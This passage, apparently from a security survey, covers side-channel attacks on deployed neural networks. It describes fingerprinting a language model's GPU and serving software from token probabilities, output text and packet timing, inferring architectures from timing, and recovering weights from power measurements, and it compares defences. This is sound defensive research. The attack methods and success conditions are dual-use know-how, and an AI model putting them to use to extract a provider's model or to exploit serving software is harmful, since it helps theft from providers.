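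Zhang and colleagues used the probabilities a known model assigned to possible next tokens to identify which of 18 combinations of GPU, number format and attention kernel it was running on. With 256 requests, they were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. In a similar test on image networks, however, they couldn't distinguish a Quadro RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, which belong to the same generation.

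Wimbauer and colleagues used only the text of a model's answers to identify the components of the system running it. They tested 30 systems that combined three GPUs with various serving programs and attention kernels. At a temperature of zero, where the model always chooses the most likely token, they identified every component correctly with as few as 113 prompts. They identified the GPU 78% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 58% of the time at 0.9, compared with 33% for guessing.

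Real services are less consistent than these test systems. Wimbauer and colleagues kept each prompt at the same position in a batch, because the position can affect the answer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it always chose the most likely token. An attacker would have to separate that variation from the differences between GPUs.

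Wimbauer and colleagues also assume that the attacker already knows the model, which is circular if the attacker is trying to discover its architecture. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on language models it had not been trained on, it identified the model's number format with 22.7% to 60.3% accuracy, with 25% expected from guessing. The test did not extend to identifying the GPU, for which they describe finding the number format as a preliminary step.

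An attacker might get around this by identifying the hardware behind a provider's public model and assuming that the provider's secret model runs on the same hardware. But the attacker still needs reference systems to train on. Wimbauer and colleagues consider getting these straightforward for open-source systems but infeasible for the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

#### Making remote measurements less useful

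A provider can make the hardware harder to identify by withholding token probabilities, though this doesn't stop an attack that uses only text. Adding noise to the outputs would help, but some customers need the same answer every time.

Against eavesdroppers, Pouryousef and colleagues suggest grouping tokens, padding packets, adding dummy packets and smoothing traffic. Random delays alone would probably not help much, since their classifier worked just as well without its timing features. Delays could help more against an attacker who relies on total response time, but if they are random and independent, the attacker can average them out over many measurements. To hide the processing time fully, the service would have to hold fast answers until a fixed time, slowing it for everyone.

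### What a recovered architecture is worth

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a public ResNet-50 to inspect machine parts. A competitor who carries out a successful timing attack learns that the network is a ResNet-50, which anyone can download, but still doesn't have the company's training data or the changes it made to the weights. If only a few public models are plausible, the competitor could also have tried each one without the attack.

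The public model may make up most of the finished product, as Anwar and colleagues say, but the attacker could have downloaded that part anyway. Knowing the architecture is more useful as a first step, because it can help an attacker train a better substitute from the model's answers or find inputs that fool both the substitute and the original. Wimbauer and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the serving software could also choose known vulnerabilities to exploit in programs such as vLLM and SGLang.

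A secret architecture is worth more, especially if the company found it through a long and expensive search. But it won't be on any attacker's list of known networks, and reconstructing it layer by layer requires much finer measurements than a customer of a web service can make. The developers of the largest language models may have the most valuable designs, but a remote attacker can usually estimate only broad properties such as depth. A secret network is more exposed in a product that anyone can buy.

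### Why the weights are harder to recover

An attacker who also obtained the weights would have a working copy of the model, but attackers can rarely recover weights from run times. Qaiss and colleagues studied how much an attacker can recover from power measurements.

As in attacks on encryption, the attacker tries possible values for each weight and keeps the one that best explains the measurements. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who observes the signal without noise. The simulated attack is much easier than a real one, and it removes any difference between devices.

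| Target | Noise-free measurements needed |
|---|---|
| AES encryption key | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple network with 8 layers | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, with 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, which they count as 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

For the networks, these are the numbers of measurements needed to match the original's accuracy. Recovering its exact weights can take more than 150,000, even for a simple network. That number grows exponentially with depth, while the total number of weights seems to have little effect.

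One reason is rounding, because two different guesses for a weight can give exactly the same predicted signal. In the common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.001 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8. Encryption mostly uses whole numbers or individual bits, which don't have this problem.

The other reason is that a network gradually discards information. An image classifier may give thousands of different pictures the same label, "cat". Values in the deeper layers therefore vary less between inputs, which gives the attacker less evidence for choosing between guesses. Qaiss and colleagues found that realistic images helped because they produced more variation in those layers than random inputs did.

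Even a little noise could increase the number of measurements needed a hundredfold. With realistic noise, recovering just the first layer took more than ten million measurements. That is broadly consistent with BarraCUDA, the attack on Jetson boards, which needed around 15 million. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that recovering all the weights exactly under realistic conditions remains an open problem. Recovering an approximate copy is easier, but that also failed at realistic noise levels in their simulations.

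### The three cases compared

| | Product the attacker can buy | Shared cloud GPU | Remote language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the backend | Easy for the chip, harder for the software | Easy for the GPU, harder for the framework | Difficult unless the provider discloses it or serves a known model |
| Obtaining a copy | Buy another unit or a development board | Rent the same GPU | Possible for open-source systems, often impossible for proprietary ones |
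| Measuring the hidden network | Detailed, including power and electromagnetic signals | Detailed with profiler access, otherwise only while sharing the GPU | Response times, plus packet sizes and timing |
| Likely result | Architecture, and possibly a few weights | Family, sometimes the exact architecture | Name of a known model, or a rough estimate of depth |
| Most useful defences | Encrypt the model file, accept only signed software, remove monitoring tools | Restrict the profiler, control driver versions, rent out whole GPUs or separate partitions | Keep the hardware secret, withhold token probabilities, group tokens and pad packets |
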